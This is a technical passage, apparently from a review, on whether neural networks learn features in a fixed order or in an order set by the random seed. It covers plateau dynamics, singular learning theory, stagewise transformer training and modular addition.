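These times are numbers of examples divided by N. The typical plateau becomes three times as long when the number of inputs rises from 100 to a million, but the difference between the runs with c = 2 and c = ½ stays at 300. The relative variation therefore shrinks, but only as 1/ln N.

Biehl, Riegler and Wöhler derived a formula of this kind heuristically in 1996. *Analyzing Neural Scaling Laws in Two-Layer Networks with Power-Law Data Spectra* (Worschech and Rosenow, 2024) restates it, and there the plateau length also includes the term −(1/2μ)·ln σ², where σ² is the variance of the initial weights. Smaller initial weights therefore lengthen the plateau, but only logarithmically.

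The equations are deterministic, so runs with the same initial overlaps follow the same path in a large network. But different seeds give initial overlaps that differ by order 1/√N, and the plateau turns this into a difference in timing that remains however large N is. If the initial overlaps are replaced by their common limit, R = 0, each student unit continues to have the same overlap with every teacher unit, and the equations predict that the student never specializes.

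The order of the examples can also shift the end of the plateau. The random effects of individual examples add up to about 1/√N, which is as large as the initial asymmetry, and the same exponential growth amplifies both. This contribution becomes small at low learning rates because the noise averages out over more examples. The initial overlaps therefore strictly determine the dynamics on the plateau only in the limit of small learning rates.

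None of this rules out a shared order. Suppose that two features start from overlaps of about 1/√N and grow independently, the first at rate μ₁ and the second at a lower rate μ₂. The typical gap between the times at which they emerge is

½·ln N·(1/μ₂ − 1/μ₁).

This gap widens as N grows, while the random shifts stay the same size. A large enough network therefore learns the faster-growing feature first from nearly every seed, even though the learning times still vary. But ln N grows so slowly that the required N may be impractically large. If the rates differ by 10 percent and the starting overlaps are Gaussian, N must exceed 10²⁸ for the gap to be twice the standard deviation of the difference between the random shifts.

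In Saad and Solla's example, the teacher units are equally strong and the student units specialize together, so there is no order among the features to predict. With every seed, though, the student learns the common part of the function before the individual features. The same holds when the student has more units than the teacher. In *Soft Mode in the Dynamics of Over-realizable On-line Learning*, Richert, Worschech and Rosenow (2021) trained a student with four units on a teacher with two. The student's units were still all alike during a plateau, after which two matched one teacher unit and two matched the other. The plateau lengthened in proportion to the number of student units, but only because the paper's scaling of the output lowers the effective learning rate. Raising the learning rate by the same factor made the curves coincide.

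### Exit times for a quadratic target

The dependence on the seed is easiest to calculate when there is only one direction to learn. Arnaboldi, Krzakala and colleagues (2024), in *Escaping mediocrity*, used the target y = (θ·x)², which has an information exponent of 2. The student is a single squaring unit with a weight vector of fixed length, and m is its overlap with θ, scaled to lie between −1 and 1. If the labels contain no noise and t is the number of examples multiplied by η/N, the deterministic equation is

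dm/dt = 4(1 − 6η)·m·(1 − m²).

While m is small, it grows exponentially at the rate 4(1 − 6η), so the learning rate has to be below 1/6. The exit time is the time at which the loss has fallen by a chosen fraction F. For a run that starts at m = c/√N, it is approximately

t_exit = ln(F·N/c² + 1 − F) / (8(1 − 6η)).

The equation is deterministic, but the exit time varies between seeds because c is random. With 3,000 inputs, a learning rate of 0.01 and F = 0.1, a run with c = 1 needs about 228,000 examples, one with c = ½ about 283,000, and one with c = 0.1 about 412,000. The average over many seeds is about 278,000, higher than for c = 1, because unusually small starting overlaps delay training more than unusually large ones speed it up.

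Arnaboldi and colleagues then tested whether the noise from individual examples also matters. They trained several networks, each with 3,000 inputs, from the same initial weights, and compared them with the deterministic equation and a version of it that includes random noise. Only the noisy version reproduced the spread between the runs. But the noise barely changed the exit times, so the deterministic equation predicted them well enough, except when m starts at exactly 0, where only the noisy version escapes.

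This agreement probably depends on the learning rate. According to the equations, the noise that builds up during the search is about a quarter as large as a typical starting overlap at η = 0.01. At η = 1/12, the rate for which the deterministic formula gives the fewest examples, the noise is about as large as the overlap. Two runs with the same initial weights but different examples could then leave the plateau at noticeably different times.

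Extra hidden units change the exit time only by a constant factor. With noise-free labels and the best learning rate for each width, an infinitely wide student needs one sixth as many examples as a single unit, and the time still grows like ln N. Width has a larger effect on how much the exit time varies. With p units, the exit time depends on the sum of their p squared starting overlaps, which fluctuates less relative to its size as p grows. The random part of the exit time therefore shrinks roughly like 1/√p. In simulations of wide networks, the average exit time over seeds became indistinguishable from the exit time for a typical start. When many units learn the same direction, width can remove a dependence on the seed that adding inputs does not.

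### Inputs with unequal variances

All these calculations assume that the inputs are independent and have equal variance. Worschech and Rosenow gave the committee machine Gaussian inputs whose variances along different directions follow a power law, as they roughly do in many real datasets. The equations then require additional overlaps that weight each direction by its variance or a power of it. A few high-variance directions can dominate these weighted sums, in which case the randomness doesn't average out, even if there are many low-variance directions.

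Worschech and Rosenow conclude that both the height and the length of the plateau can vary between initializations, even at small learning rates. Part of this variation comes from changes in the task, because they draw a new teacher as well as a new student each time. The heights depend on the teacher's weighted overlaps, which would stay the same if the task were fixed. But the same calculation applies to the student's random weights, so the weighted overlaps at the start of training don't shrink towards a common value either, and Reents and Urbanczik's condition on the initial overlaps fails.

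Unequal variances also shorten the plateau. For large networks, Worschech and Rosenow found that the time needed to escape the plateau is proportional to M²/(ηL), where M is the number of hidden units in each network and L is the number of distinct variances. With two hidden units and 1,024 inputs, the plateau disappeared as L increased. Differences between runs then have less time to grow, but they start out larger.

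### Networks as wide as their input

Fifteen overlaps are a useful summary of a network with three hidden units. If the student and the teacher each have 1,000 units, there are a million overlaps between them, and following each one no longer simplifies anything. *Mesoscopic learning dynamics of extensive-width neural networks* (October 2026) studies this case by letting the number of hidden units K grow in proportion to N. Instead of individual overlaps, it follows their distribution. In its simplest form, the summary is a series of sums over all pairs of a student unit i and a teacher unit n:

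S_p = (1/K) · Σ (R_in)^p

Here the overlaps are scaled so that a perfect match between two units gives 1. Pairs of student units have corresponding sums. The loss splits into one part for each Hermite degree, and the part of degree p depends only on the sums with power p. S₁ and S₂ therefore measure how well the student has learned the target's linear and quadratic parts, respectively.

Early in training, these two collective variables are enough to describe learning. S₁ changes first, over about N/η examples. At each step it moves a fixed fraction of the remaining distance towards the teacher's value, so it follows a smooth curve without a plateau. S₂ changes over about N²/η examples. Its equation requires an approximation, Gaussian closure, which treats the individual overlaps as jointly Gaussian. This second stage is missing if the activation function has no quadratic part, as with tanh.

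The case for agreement between seeds is stronger here than on Saad and Solla's plateau. Random initial weights make S₁ fluctuate by about 1/√N and S₂ by about 1/N. The teacher pulls both variables directly towards their final values, and neither has to grow exponentially from a tiny random value, so small initial differences stay small. Two seeds should therefore learn the linear and quadratic parts in the same order and at nearly the same times.

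When these stages are over, the student's weights match the teacher's except for a rotation that mixes the hidden units. Each individual overlap is still only about 1/√N. Specialization then breaks the Gaussian approximation, because some overlaps become far larger than the rest, and no small set of variables is known that describes what follows from a random start. The paper can still estimate when specialization begins. Let r be the lowest degree above 2 in the activation function's Hermite expansion, which is 3 for tanh and 4 for ReLU. Once the student has learned the lower degrees, the growth of a single overlap R is roughly proportional to

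(η/(KN)) · R^(r−1).

The student unit's largest overlap grows fastest. Because each unit has K teacher units to choose from, this overlap starts at about √(ln K/K), somewhat above the typical value. Integrating the growth from there to a value of order one gives a specialization time proportional to

K^(1 + r/2) / (η·(ln K)^((r−2)/2)).

For a ReLU network this is K³/(η·ln K). Doubling both the width and the number of inputs doubles the time for the linear part, quadruples the time for the quadratic part, and, at widths of a few hundred, makes specialization take about seven times as long. In large networks these times are so far apart that an unusual seed could hardly change the order of the three stages. But the formula gives no order among the teacher's K features, because their weights all come from the same random distribution.

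The argument assumes that the collective variables concentrate, meaning that each takes practically the same value in every run throughout training. Rigorous proofs of this exist for two-layer networks with few hidden units, but not for networks whose width grows with the input. The scaling law for the specialization time also assumes that the other units don't, on average, cancel the growth of the largest overlaps, and it doesn't predict how much the time varies between seeds. The time should vary less than with three units, because specialization here involves a sizeable share of the K units, each with its own random start, but this hasn't been proved.

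The simulations support the equations more directly than they support agreement between seeds. In networks with 100 inputs and 400 hidden units, the two-variable theory closely matched the loss down to the plateau before specialization for ReLU, tanh and ELU activation functions. For an activation function with only linear and quadratic parts, it matched the loss all the way to zero. Another test compared the predicted and measured values of S₁ and S₂ in ReLU networks with 100 inputs and several widths. The predicted curve for each run started from that seed's own initial values, so the good match shows that the starting values determine the path, but not that different seeds follow the same path.

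To check the predicted specialization time, the study trained networks with equal numbers of inputs and hidden units, up to 560 of each, and activation functions with r from 3 to 6. It defined the start of specialization as the point when a measure of the match between student and teacher units rose 0.1 above its plateau value. At a constant learning rate of 0.1, the measured times depended on size as predicted for all four values of r.

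This was better than expected, because the formula ignores the noise from individual examples, and that noise should have required smaller learning rates in larger networks. The paper attributes the better result to an effect it calls quadratic shielding. A random example pushes the weights away from values that fit the linear and quadratic parts of the target, but the gradient for those parts soon pulls them back, which keeps much of the noise from accumulating. For ReLU, the paper estimates that this allows a learning rate about 75 times higher.

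An experiment tested the explanation by training 16 students, each on different examples. All of them started from the same weights and had the same teacher, with 100 inputs and 100 hidden units. Over short periods on the plateau, their overlaps drifted apart as fast as expected from the noise of single examples. Over longer periods they drifted apart more slowly, and the rate depended on the strength of the degree-r term as the theory predicts. Shielding should therefore reduce the effect of data order on the timing of specialization, although the experiment measured the spread of the overlaps, not when the students specialized.

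In ReLU networks, the initial weights also affect the outcome. The terms that drive specialization have even degree, so a student unit can turn towards a teacher unit or in the opposite direction, depending on the sign of its initial overlap. When the output weights are fixed, a perfect fit is possible only if the student units turn towards the teacher units, and the networks get stuck with some units pointing the opposite way. Tanh and ELU networks avoid this because their expansions contain odd terms above degree 1.

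A wide teacher may also make specialization less abrupt as the dataset grows. *Unified Description of Learning Dynamics in the Soft Committee Machine* (Afanah and Rosenow, 2025) replaces the individual overlaps of a ReLU committee machine with three averages, which still work when the student has more hidden units than inputs. If the teacher has far fewer units than inputs, the student specializes at a sharp threshold in the amount of data. If the teacher's width is a sizeable fraction of the number of inputs, the threshold disappears and the error falls smoothly. The paper calculates which state is most likely at each dataset size by weighing each state's error against the volume of weight settings that produce it, so these results don't describe the path of gradient descent.

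## Redundant solutions are preferred early: singular learning theory

Singular learning theory is also based on weighing a solution's error against the volume of weight settings that produce it. The statistician Sumio Watanabe developed it for models such as neural networks, in which many different weight settings compute the same function. Daniel Murfet, Jesse Hoogland, Zhongtian Chen and their colleagues have applied it to the stages of training. In their account, a network first reaches solutions that leave many of its weights free to vary, and later moves to more accurate solutions that leave fewer free. The order would then come from the loss function, which all seeds share.

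### Degeneracy and the learning coefficient

A solution is degenerate if the weights can change in some direction without affecting the loss. In the two-weight network, for example, they can move along the curve uv = 1. Unused hidden units add more degeneracy, because if a unit's output weight is zero, its input weights can take any value.

The learning coefficient λ measures how degenerate a solution is. As ε shrinks, the volume of nearby weight settings whose loss is within ε of the solution's loss shrinks roughly like ε^λ, so a small λ means that a relatively large volume remains.

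If the loss is w², for example, w has to lie between −√ε and √ε. The width of this interval is proportional to ε^(1/2), so λ = 1/2. If the loss is w⁴, the width is proportional to ε^(1/4), and λ = 1/4. With ε = 0.0001, the first interval is 0.02 wide and the second 0.2. A weight that doesn't affect the loss contributes nothing to λ. When the loss is a sum of separate terms, their contributions add up, so w₁² + w₂⁴ + w₃⁴ has λ = 1.

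An ordinary weight contributes 1/2 to λ, so 2λ is the effective number of parameters. The two-weight network has one effective parameter, because only the product uv matters. Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024) point out in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers* that λ does not measure curvature. The valley of 100w² is ten times narrower than that of w², but both have λ = 1/2.

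### When one solution replaces another

Bayesian learning assigns a probability to every setting of the weights instead of searching for a single best one. It starts with a distribution called the prior and updates it as data arrive. After n examples, the updated distribution, called the posterior, gives each setting a probability proportional to its prior probability times e^(−nL), where L is the setting's average loss.

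How much probability ends up near a given solution depends on its loss and on the room around it. Settings whose loss exceeds the solution's by much more than 1/n lose nearly all their probability. The rest occupy a volume proportional to (1/n)^λ, so the total is about e^(−nL)·n^(−λ). The negative logarithm of this total is the free energy,

F = nL + λ·ln n.

The posterior concentrates on the solution with the lowest F. The first term penalizes errors and the second penalizes solutions that need precisely set weights. Because n grows faster than ln n, accuracy matters more as data accumulate. A solution with a higher loss and a lower λ gives way to a more accurate one when

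n·ΔL = Δλ·ln n,

where ΔL and Δλ are the differences in loss and in λ. Suppose a network has three solutions:

| Solution | L | λ | F at n = 50 | F at n = 1,000 | F at n = 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 2 | **33** | 514 | 50,023 |
| B | 0.3 | 10 | 54 | **369** | 30,115 |
| C | 0.29 | 30 | 132 | 497 | **29,345** |

The most probable solution changes from A to B when 0.2n = 8·ln n, near n = 215, and from B to C when 0.01n = 20·ln n, near n = 20,000. The changes are abrupt because probabilities depend exponentially on F. With 195 examples, A is about 24 times as probable as B under the posterior, and with 235, B is about 28 times as probable as A.

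Under the formula, the posterior can also skip a solution. If B's loss were 0.45, B would overtake A only after C had, and the posterior would move straight from A to C.

This calculation doesn't use the initial weights. The data distribution and the architecture determine L and λ, and therefore the order. The particular training examples can shift a change, because a small sample gives only a rough estimate of ΔL. The prior can also shift a change, or remove it, by adding a constant to each F. If two solutions have the same L and λ, the formula doesn't determine which comes first.

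### From posteriors to gradient descent

However, the formula describes how a posterior changes as examples accumulate, while gradient descent moves a single setting of the weights step by step. A posterior can shift its probability to a distant region when more data arrive, but gradient descent has to get there in small steps, usually on a loss function that stays the same throughout training.

*Math for AI safety* (2026) acknowledges that the theory is exact only for Bayesian learning, but cites work by Khan and Rue that derives stochastic gradient descent as an approximation to a Bayesian update. Langevin dynamics, which adds random noise of the right size to every step of gradient descent, provides a more direct link. Under this method, the weights eventually visit each region in proportion to its posterior probability.

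*Phase Transitions in Attention* (2026) explains that the final solution can depend on the order in which two limits are taken. Training for an unlimited time and then reducing the noise to zero leads to the solution with the most posterior probability. Removing the noise first gives gradient flow, which can stay forever at a solution that noisy training would eventually leave.

### Polygons in a toy network

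In *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition*, Chen, Lau and colleagues (2023) compared the two kinds of learning on a network small enough to calculate λ exactly for some solutions. The network receives six numbers, only one of which is nonzero at a time, compresses them into two numbers and outputs an estimate of all six. It encodes each input as an arrow in the plane and gives it a bias. In the solutions they studied, the arrows point to the corners of a regular polygon. The 6-gon represents all six inputs, and the 5-gon leaves one out.

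These arrows and biases amount to 18 parameters. Rotating all the arrows together changes nothing, so the 6-gon fixes 17 parameters and has λ = 8.5. In the 5-gon, the arrow and bias of the ignored input can vary, which frees three more parameters and lowers λ to 7. A third solution is a 5-gon that always outputs 1/12, the average value, for the ignored input.

| Solution | λ | Loss |
|---|---|---|
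| 5-gon | 7 | 0.0687 |
| 5-gon with a constant guess | 8.5 | 0.0618 |
| 6-gon | 8.5 | 0.0482 |

The simple formula predicts that the 6-gon replaces the 5-gon at about n = 445. When Chen and colleagues added a constant for the prior, which penalizes the 6-gon's larger weights, the prediction rose to 601. They then sampled from the posterior, using ten datasets of each size, and found the change between 600 and 700 examples. The theory therefore worked well for Bayesian learning.

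The results for gradient descent were more mixed. Chen and colleagues trained networks from 30 seeds on 1,000 examples, starting near a high-loss 4-gon to make transitions easier to observe. Only a minority of the runs made any transition. In those that did, the plateaus matched known polygon solutions, and the estimated λ rose at each drop in the loss. They never saw gradient descent move from the 5-gon to the 6-gon, even though the 6-gon has higher posterior probability at this sample size. They suggest that a transition can fail to happen in training if the two solutions are far apart or a high barrier separates them.

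Gradient descent also moved from the plain 5-gon to the 5-gon with a constant guess. According to the free energy formula, the version with the constant guess has the higher posterior probability of the two only above about 1,600 examples, and by then the 6-gon is more probable than both, so training visited a solution that is never the most probable one.

Chen and colleagues proposed a weaker link, the Bayesian antecedent hypothesis: whenever training moves from one solution to another, the posterior also switches between those two at some sample size. A switch in the posterior need not have a matching transition in training. They judged that the hypothesis likely holds for all the transitions they observed except two, for which the evidence was inconclusive.

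This test is fairly easy to pass. If we ignore the constants, the posterior's preference switches whenever the loss falls and λ rises. Other theories also give reason to expect λ to rise, because a network that learns a new mode or recruits a new unit uses more of its weights. The runs also didn't all follow the same sequence, since some ended at four-sided solutions and others at five-sided ones.

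### Stages in small transformers

Researchers can't calculate λ exactly for larger networks, so they estimate it. Starting from the current weights, they run gradient descent with added noise and a pull back towards the starting point. They then multiply the average rise in loss by nβ, where a larger β means less noise, to get the estimate. If the loss is w², this product averages 1/2 as the weight fluctuates, and if the loss is w⁴, it averages 1/4, which are the values of λ for those losses.

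Hoogland and colleagues applied this method throughout the training of two small transformers. One was a language model with two layers of attention heads and about 3 million parameters. They placed a stage boundary wherever the estimated λ levelled off, then looked for changes in the model's behaviour and structure.

| Stage | Training steps | Main change |
|---|---|---|
| LM1 | 0 to 900 | Predicts the next token from the current one |
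| LM2 | 900 to 6,500 | Uses token positions and learns common longer sequences |
| LM3 | 6,500 to 8,500 | Heads that attend to the previous token develop |
| LM4 | 8,500 to 17,000 | Induction heads form, which let the model continue repeated sequences |
| LM5 | 17,000 to 50,000 | No major change identified |

During LM2, the heads that would form the induction mechanism in a later stage began to use one another's outputs, before this change was visible in their attention patterns or the model's predictions.

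The other transformer, with about 50,000 parameters, learned to do regression from examples in its input. It first learned the best prediction that ignores the examples, and then learned to use them. In the next two stages it kept improving on typical inputs but got worse on unusually large ones. Standard measures of curvature showed only one of the four stage boundaries that λ showed.

Hoogland and colleagues repeated both experiments with five seeds, which changed the initial weights and the order of the data. The regression model went through the same five stages every time, with very little variation. The language model always went through the first four stages, but in three of the five runs the last stage split further. This is good evidence that the λ curve has a repeatable shape, but weaker evidence about the order in which abilities appear, because the comparison across seeds used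 the loss and λ curves and did not repeat the detailed analysis of what each model had learned.

Another limitation is that the theory defines λ at a local minimum, but λ is estimated during training, when the network is usually not at one. The plateaus in a linear network's training are also saddles rather than minima, and the rank rises by one at each. Hoogland and colleagues still obtained stable estimates, but they consider it an open problem why the method works away from a minimum. *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data* (2026) describes a proposed extension of the theory that treats the neighbourhood of each point on the training path as one of the solutions a Bayesian learner chooses between.

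λ fell during stage LM3 in the language model and during the two stages in which the regression model became worse on large inputs. The usual trade-off doesn't explain these declines. In the regression model, many weights in the final normalization layer went to zero over this period, which probably accounts for part of the decline.

*Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) describes a related experiment with transformers trained on a moderately diverse set of regression tasks. The models first behaved like ridge regression, a standard method that works for tasks in general, and later specialized in the tasks they had been trained on. Carroll and colleagues explain this as a shift in the balance between loss and complexity, and their estimates of λ support the explanation.

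### Four seeds of one language model

*Embryology of a Language Model* compares four seeds of Hoogland and colleagues' language model in more detail. For each token in its context, it measures how strongly each of the 16 attention heads supports or opposes the prediction of that token, using the same kind of noisy sampling as the estimates of λ. These 16 numbers determine the token's position on a map, where tokens with similar numbers lie close together.

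Early in training, the map is thin and elongated, with different kinds of token mixed together. It thickens as the induction heads form, and tokens that continue a repeated sequence separate from word endings. Models trained from different seeds use different heads for tasks such as induction, but every final map has a fin of spaces and line breaks that follow other spaces or line breaks. Tokens farther out on the fin follow more of these characters, which suggests the model has learned to count them.

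The fin develops from the group of tokens that breaks away from the main body in only two of the four seeds. In the first seed, this group had separated by step 9,000. One end had rejoined the body by step 17,500, and the other rejoined later. The study doesn't explain why the seeds differ.

Timing could explain part of the difference. The study compares maps at only four checkpoints, at the same steps for every seed, although the stage boundaries vary slightly between seeds. The maps would not show a brief separation between two checkpoints. If the difference is real, the seeds reached the same final structure by different routes. The free energy formula does little to explain that, because it compares solutions and not the paths between them.

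### A test in reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a network learns from rewards instead of correct answers. In *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026) proved a version of the free energy formula for this setting, in which regret, the shortfall from the best possible reward, replaces the loss. They then tested the formula's predictions on networks trained by gradient descent.

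The network controlled a mouse looking for cheese on an 11-by-11 grid. In some episodes the cheese was in the top-left corner, and in the others it was in a random place. Training typically went through three stages:

1. The mouse moves up or left with equal probability, wherever the cheese is.
2. It heads for the top-left corner and passes through the cheese if that is on the way.
3. It goes straight to the cheese.

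The theory predicts that regret falls and λ rises from each stage to the next. In 25 runs with one group of settings, the average estimate of λ rose from 28 to 126 to 329 across the three stages. Elliott and colleagues chose these settings because they most often produced both transitions, so the result shows what happens when the stages occur but not how often they occur.

They also varied how often the cheese was in a random place and how much a delay reduced the reward, with 14 or 15 seeds for each of twelve combinations. The first stage always began early, but the times of the later transitions varied. Every run skipped the second stage with two of the combinations, and only some runs skipped it with a third.

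Under the free energy formula, a solution can be skipped when its advantage over the previous one is too small. This fits the direction of the result, because runs skipped the second stage when delays reduced the reward only slightly, which is when a more direct route to the corner brings less benefit. Near the boundary between skipping a stage and visiting it, the seed determined which of the two happened. Even there, the networks moved from the simpler policy to the more complex one.

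Elliott and colleagues treat this as a test of qualitative predictions. They compare Bayesian learning with gradient descent by letting n be the number of episodes the network has seen so far, but nobody has worked out how the posterior at that n relates to the weights gradient descent reaches.

### Drift among equally good solutions

In the mouse experiment, λ also fell gradually during the third stage, while the mouse's behaviour hardly changed. The formula allows this, since lowering λ at a constant loss lowers F. A recent mathematical result suggests how noisy training could lower λ in this way.

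*Langevin dynamics along the zero set of real-analytic potentials* (Larsson, 2026) studied gradient descent with small random noise, starting at a point where the loss is zero. One example has two weights and the loss x₁⁴·x₂². This loss is zero along both axes, but away from the origin, λ is 1/2 on the x₁-axis and 1/4 on the x₂-axis.

Suppose training starts on the x₁-axis. The noise keeps pushing x₂ slightly away from zero, and the resulting loss is smaller when x₁ is small. On average, this pulls x₁ towards zero with a force proportional to 1/x₁, which grows without limit near the x₂-axis. Once the weights reach that axis, they stay on it. In Larsson's more general result, training likewise drifts from less degenerate solutions to more degenerate ones and does not return.

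This only partly links λ to a training process. Larsson derived the expected motion in the limit of small learning rates but didn't prove that training converges to it. The analysis also excludes ReLU networks and assumes noise of equal strength in every direction. The noise in ordinary stochastic gradient descent depends on the direction and the current weights, and can leave training stuck along a degenerate direction. Corlouer, Semler and colleagues (2026) make this point in *Stochastic Gradient Descent in the Saddle-to-Saddle Regime of Deep Linear Networks* and find that such noise mainly changes the timing of the modes, not their order. Larsson's result also describes movement only among solutions with the same loss, so it doesn't explain when a network leaves one plateau for a lower one.

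## The seed can decide the order: near-equal signals and symmetric tasks

The explanations so far derive the order of learning from something every run shares, such as the data or the architecture. They work less well when two features are about equally strong and equally complex, because the random initial weights can then determine which one the network learns first. In some tasks the features are so alike that no property of the data could rank them.

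### A head start against a stronger signal

The two-layer linear network shows how close two signals have to be for this to happen. A mode with singular value s that starts at w(0) is half learned at time (1/2s)·ln(s/w(0) − 1). Call the stronger mode 1 and the weaker one 2. The starting values are tiny, so we can drop the −1. The weaker mode then reaches its halfway mark first if

ln(s₂/w₂(0)) / s₂ < ln(s₁/w₁(0)) / s₁,

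which is the same as

w₂(0)/s₂ > (w₁(0)/s₁)^(s₂/s₁).

The table shows how many times larger than w₁(0) the weaker mode has to start, for s₂ = 1.

| Strength gap | w₁(0) = 10⁻³ | w₁(0) = 10⁻⁶ | w₁(0) = 10⁻¹² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.06 | 1.1 | 1.3 |
| 5% | 1.3 | 1.8 | 3.6 |
| 10% | 1.7 | 3.2 | 11 |
| 50% | 7.6 | 76 | 7,600 |

When w₁(0) = 10⁻⁶, a starting value 1.8 times larger is enough to undo a 5 percent gap, but undoing a 50 percent gap takes a factor of 76. Because w is a product of two weights, the weights only have to start 1.4 times larger in the first case and 8.7 times larger in the second.

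Random weights provide such a head start less often when there are more hidden units. While the weights are small, a mode's effective starting size is a sum of squared random numbers, one per unit, so it varies less in a wide layer. If we ignore competition between the modes, the weaker of two modes 5 percent apart in strength finishes first in about 17 percent of runs with 10 hidden units, and in about 0.1 percent with 100. With a 50 percent gap, the weaker mode practically never finishes first, even with 10 units.

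Smaller initial weights make the order more reliable because they lengthen the plateau, which gives the stronger mode more time to catch up. The weaker mode needs a head start of roughly (1/w₁(0))^(1 − s₂/s₁) to be learned first, so the largest gap that a given head start can overcome shrinks only as 1/ln(1/w₁(0)). A tenfold head start can overcome a gap of up to 22 percent at w₁(0) = 10⁻⁶ and still up to 9 percent at 10⁻¹², where the weights are a thousand times smaller. The condition is different for deeper networks, because their weights grow faster than exponentially.

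Modes this close together are also no longer learned in separate stages. In Zhang and colleagues' analysis, when the first mode's weights reach 1, the second mode's weights have grown to about ε^(1 − s₂/s₁). With a 5 percent gap and ε = 0.001, that value is 0.72, so training never comes near the saddle between the two modes. Lowering the value to 0.1 would take ε = 10⁻²¹. If both modes start at 10⁻⁶, they reach their halfway marks only 0.3 time units apart, while each takes about 2 units to go from 10 to 90 percent learned. The loss therefore falls in a single drop, and reversing the order would barely change the shape of the curve.

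### Exact ties

If two singular values are equal, the data don't determine what the two modes are. For example, the matrix with rows (2, 0) and (0, 2) can be split into one mode that links the first input to the first output and another that links the second input to the second output. It can also be split into a mode for "both inputs up" and a mode for "first up, second down". Any two perpendicular directions work equally well, so the data determine the plane that contains the modes but don't rank the directions within it.

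Zhang and colleagues proved that tied modes grow together. Within the subspace these modes span, though, random initial weights are larger along some directions than others. For example, a direction that starts four times larger than another is ahead by a time of ln 4/(2s), or about 0.7/s. This lead doesn't depend on the overall initialization scale, so making all the weights smaller lengthens the plateau without increasing the lead.

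Ben Arous, Gerbelot and Piccolo (2024), in *Stochastic gradient descent in high dimensions for multi-spiked tensor PCA*, proved a similar result for an algorithm that searches for several hidden vectors in noisy matrices. It finds each vector if their signal strengths differ enough, but only the subspace they span if the strengths are equal.

### Modular addition with one-hot inputs

Modular addition is a clear example of a nonlinear task with tied features. In Kunin and colleagues' experiment, the network learned three frequencies in order of amplitude, because the template that encoded the numbers contained them in unequal amounts. Most studies instead use one-hot inputs, where each number is a list with a single 1 and zeros elsewhere. Kunin and colleagues point out that this is a special case of their encoding. One-hot inputs contain every frequency at the same amplitude, so ranking frequencies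 by amplitude no longer gives an order.

No other rule based on the data could do so either, because the task is symmetric. If p is prime and we multiply every number by 3, keeping the remainder after division by p, all the sums stay correct. With p = 7, for example, 2 + 4 = 6 becomes 6 + 5 = 4. This relabelling turns a wave with one cycle into a wave with three, and other multipliers can turn it into a wave of any other frequency. With one-hot inputs, relabelling only changes which weight belongs to which number, and independent random weights are equally likely before and after such a change. If the network trains on all pairs of numbers, every frequency must therefore come first equally often across seeds. For p = 23 there are 11 frequencies, so each comes first in one seed out of 11 on average.

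He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, worked out how the initial weights choose between the frequencies. They analyzed hidden units that square their input and start with small weights. Inside each unit, every frequency grows separately. If α is the size of its wave in the input weights and β the size in the output weights, then approximately

dα/dt = 2p·αβ·cos D and dβ/dt = p·α²·cos D.

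D measures the misalignment between the two waves, and is twice the phase of the input wave minus the phase of the output wave. Training pulls D towards zero, and the waves grow fastest when D is zero. The frequency doesn't appear in either equation, so which frequency dominates depends only on the starting values. He and colleagues proved that if all the frequencies in a unit start at the same size, the one with the smallest misalignment comes to dominate. They call this a lottery ticket mechanism.

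Trained networks do end up with different frequencies. *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023) examined small transformers trained on addition modulo 113, where 56 frequencies are available. The networks trained from four additional seeds each relied on 3 or 4 frequencies, and the frequencies differed between seeds. If two networks each picked 4 of the 56 at random, they would have none in common about three quarters of the time. The loss curves had similar shapes, but the seeds also differed in when grokking occurred, which is when a network suddenly generalizes long after fitting its training examples.

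Once the initial weights are fixed, the frequencies a network ends up using are no longer arbitrary. *Survival of the Fittest Representation* (2024) removed frequencies from a network's initial weights before training. The network learned the task well when its two fittest frequencies were left, but not when two random ones were left. When only the fittest one was left, some of the removed frequencies returned during training, and the network ended up with four.

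The difference between seeds also affects the outputs. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) compared networks trained on addition modulo 31 from different initial weights, with the same training examples. Their logits, the scores they give to each possible answer, had a correlation of 0.446. If each network used 7 of the 15 available frequencies equally, and these were chosen independently, the expected overlap would be 7/15, which would give a correlation of about 0.47. Networks trained with different learning rules had similar correlations, between 0.427 and 0.467, so changing the rule altered the outputs no more than changing the seed.

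### When the features differ slightly in kind

Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, extended the experiment to tasks whose features are not exact copies of one another. Modular addition is an example of a group operation, a way of combining two elements into a third. Another example is combining two rearrangements of five objects into the single rearrangement that has the same effect as doing one after the other. Instead of frequencies, the network can use irreducible representations, which turn each rearrangement into a matrix so that multiplying two matrices gives the matrix for the combined rearrangement. The simplest, called sign, uses the numbers +1 and −1. Others use matrices with up to six rows.

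In Chughtai and colleagues' main network, the sign representation appeared around epoch 250, and a larger one, called standard, around epoch 50,000. These two accounted for 85 percent of the variance in the logits. Across 50 seeds, smaller representations generally came first, but not always. Networks also varied in how many representations they learned and which ones.

Every network Chughtai and colleagues studied still used the same general method, which was to multiply matrices. They call this weak universality, meaning that networks share principles but not the particular features that carry them out. They found evidence against strong universality, in which networks share the features too.

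### Greedy selection

Ren, Nichani and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence and scaling laws in SGD learning of shallow neural networks*, proved a theorem that combines signal strength and luck in one formula. The target is a sum of P features, each with its own direction and strength a:

f(x) = a₁·σ(θ₁·x) + a₂·σ(θ₂·x) + … + a_P·σ(θ_P·x)

The inputs are Gaussian and the directions are perpendicular. The function σ is even and has an information exponent 2I of at least 4. The network has m hidden neurons with the same activation function, and the length of each neuron's weight vector also determines the size of its output.

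Take an information exponent of 4, and let z be the squared overlap between a neuron and a feature. While z is small, it follows

dz/dt = 8a·z².

As with quadratic units, 1/z falls at a constant rate, here 8a, so the neuron finds the feature at about t = 1/(8a·z(0)). For a general exponent, the learning time is proportional to

1 / (a · overlap(0)^(2I − 2)).

When the exponent is 4, a feature's strength and its squared starting overlap affect the order equally, so a feature that is 10 percent weaker can still be learned first if some neuron starts with a squared overlap more than 11 percent larger.

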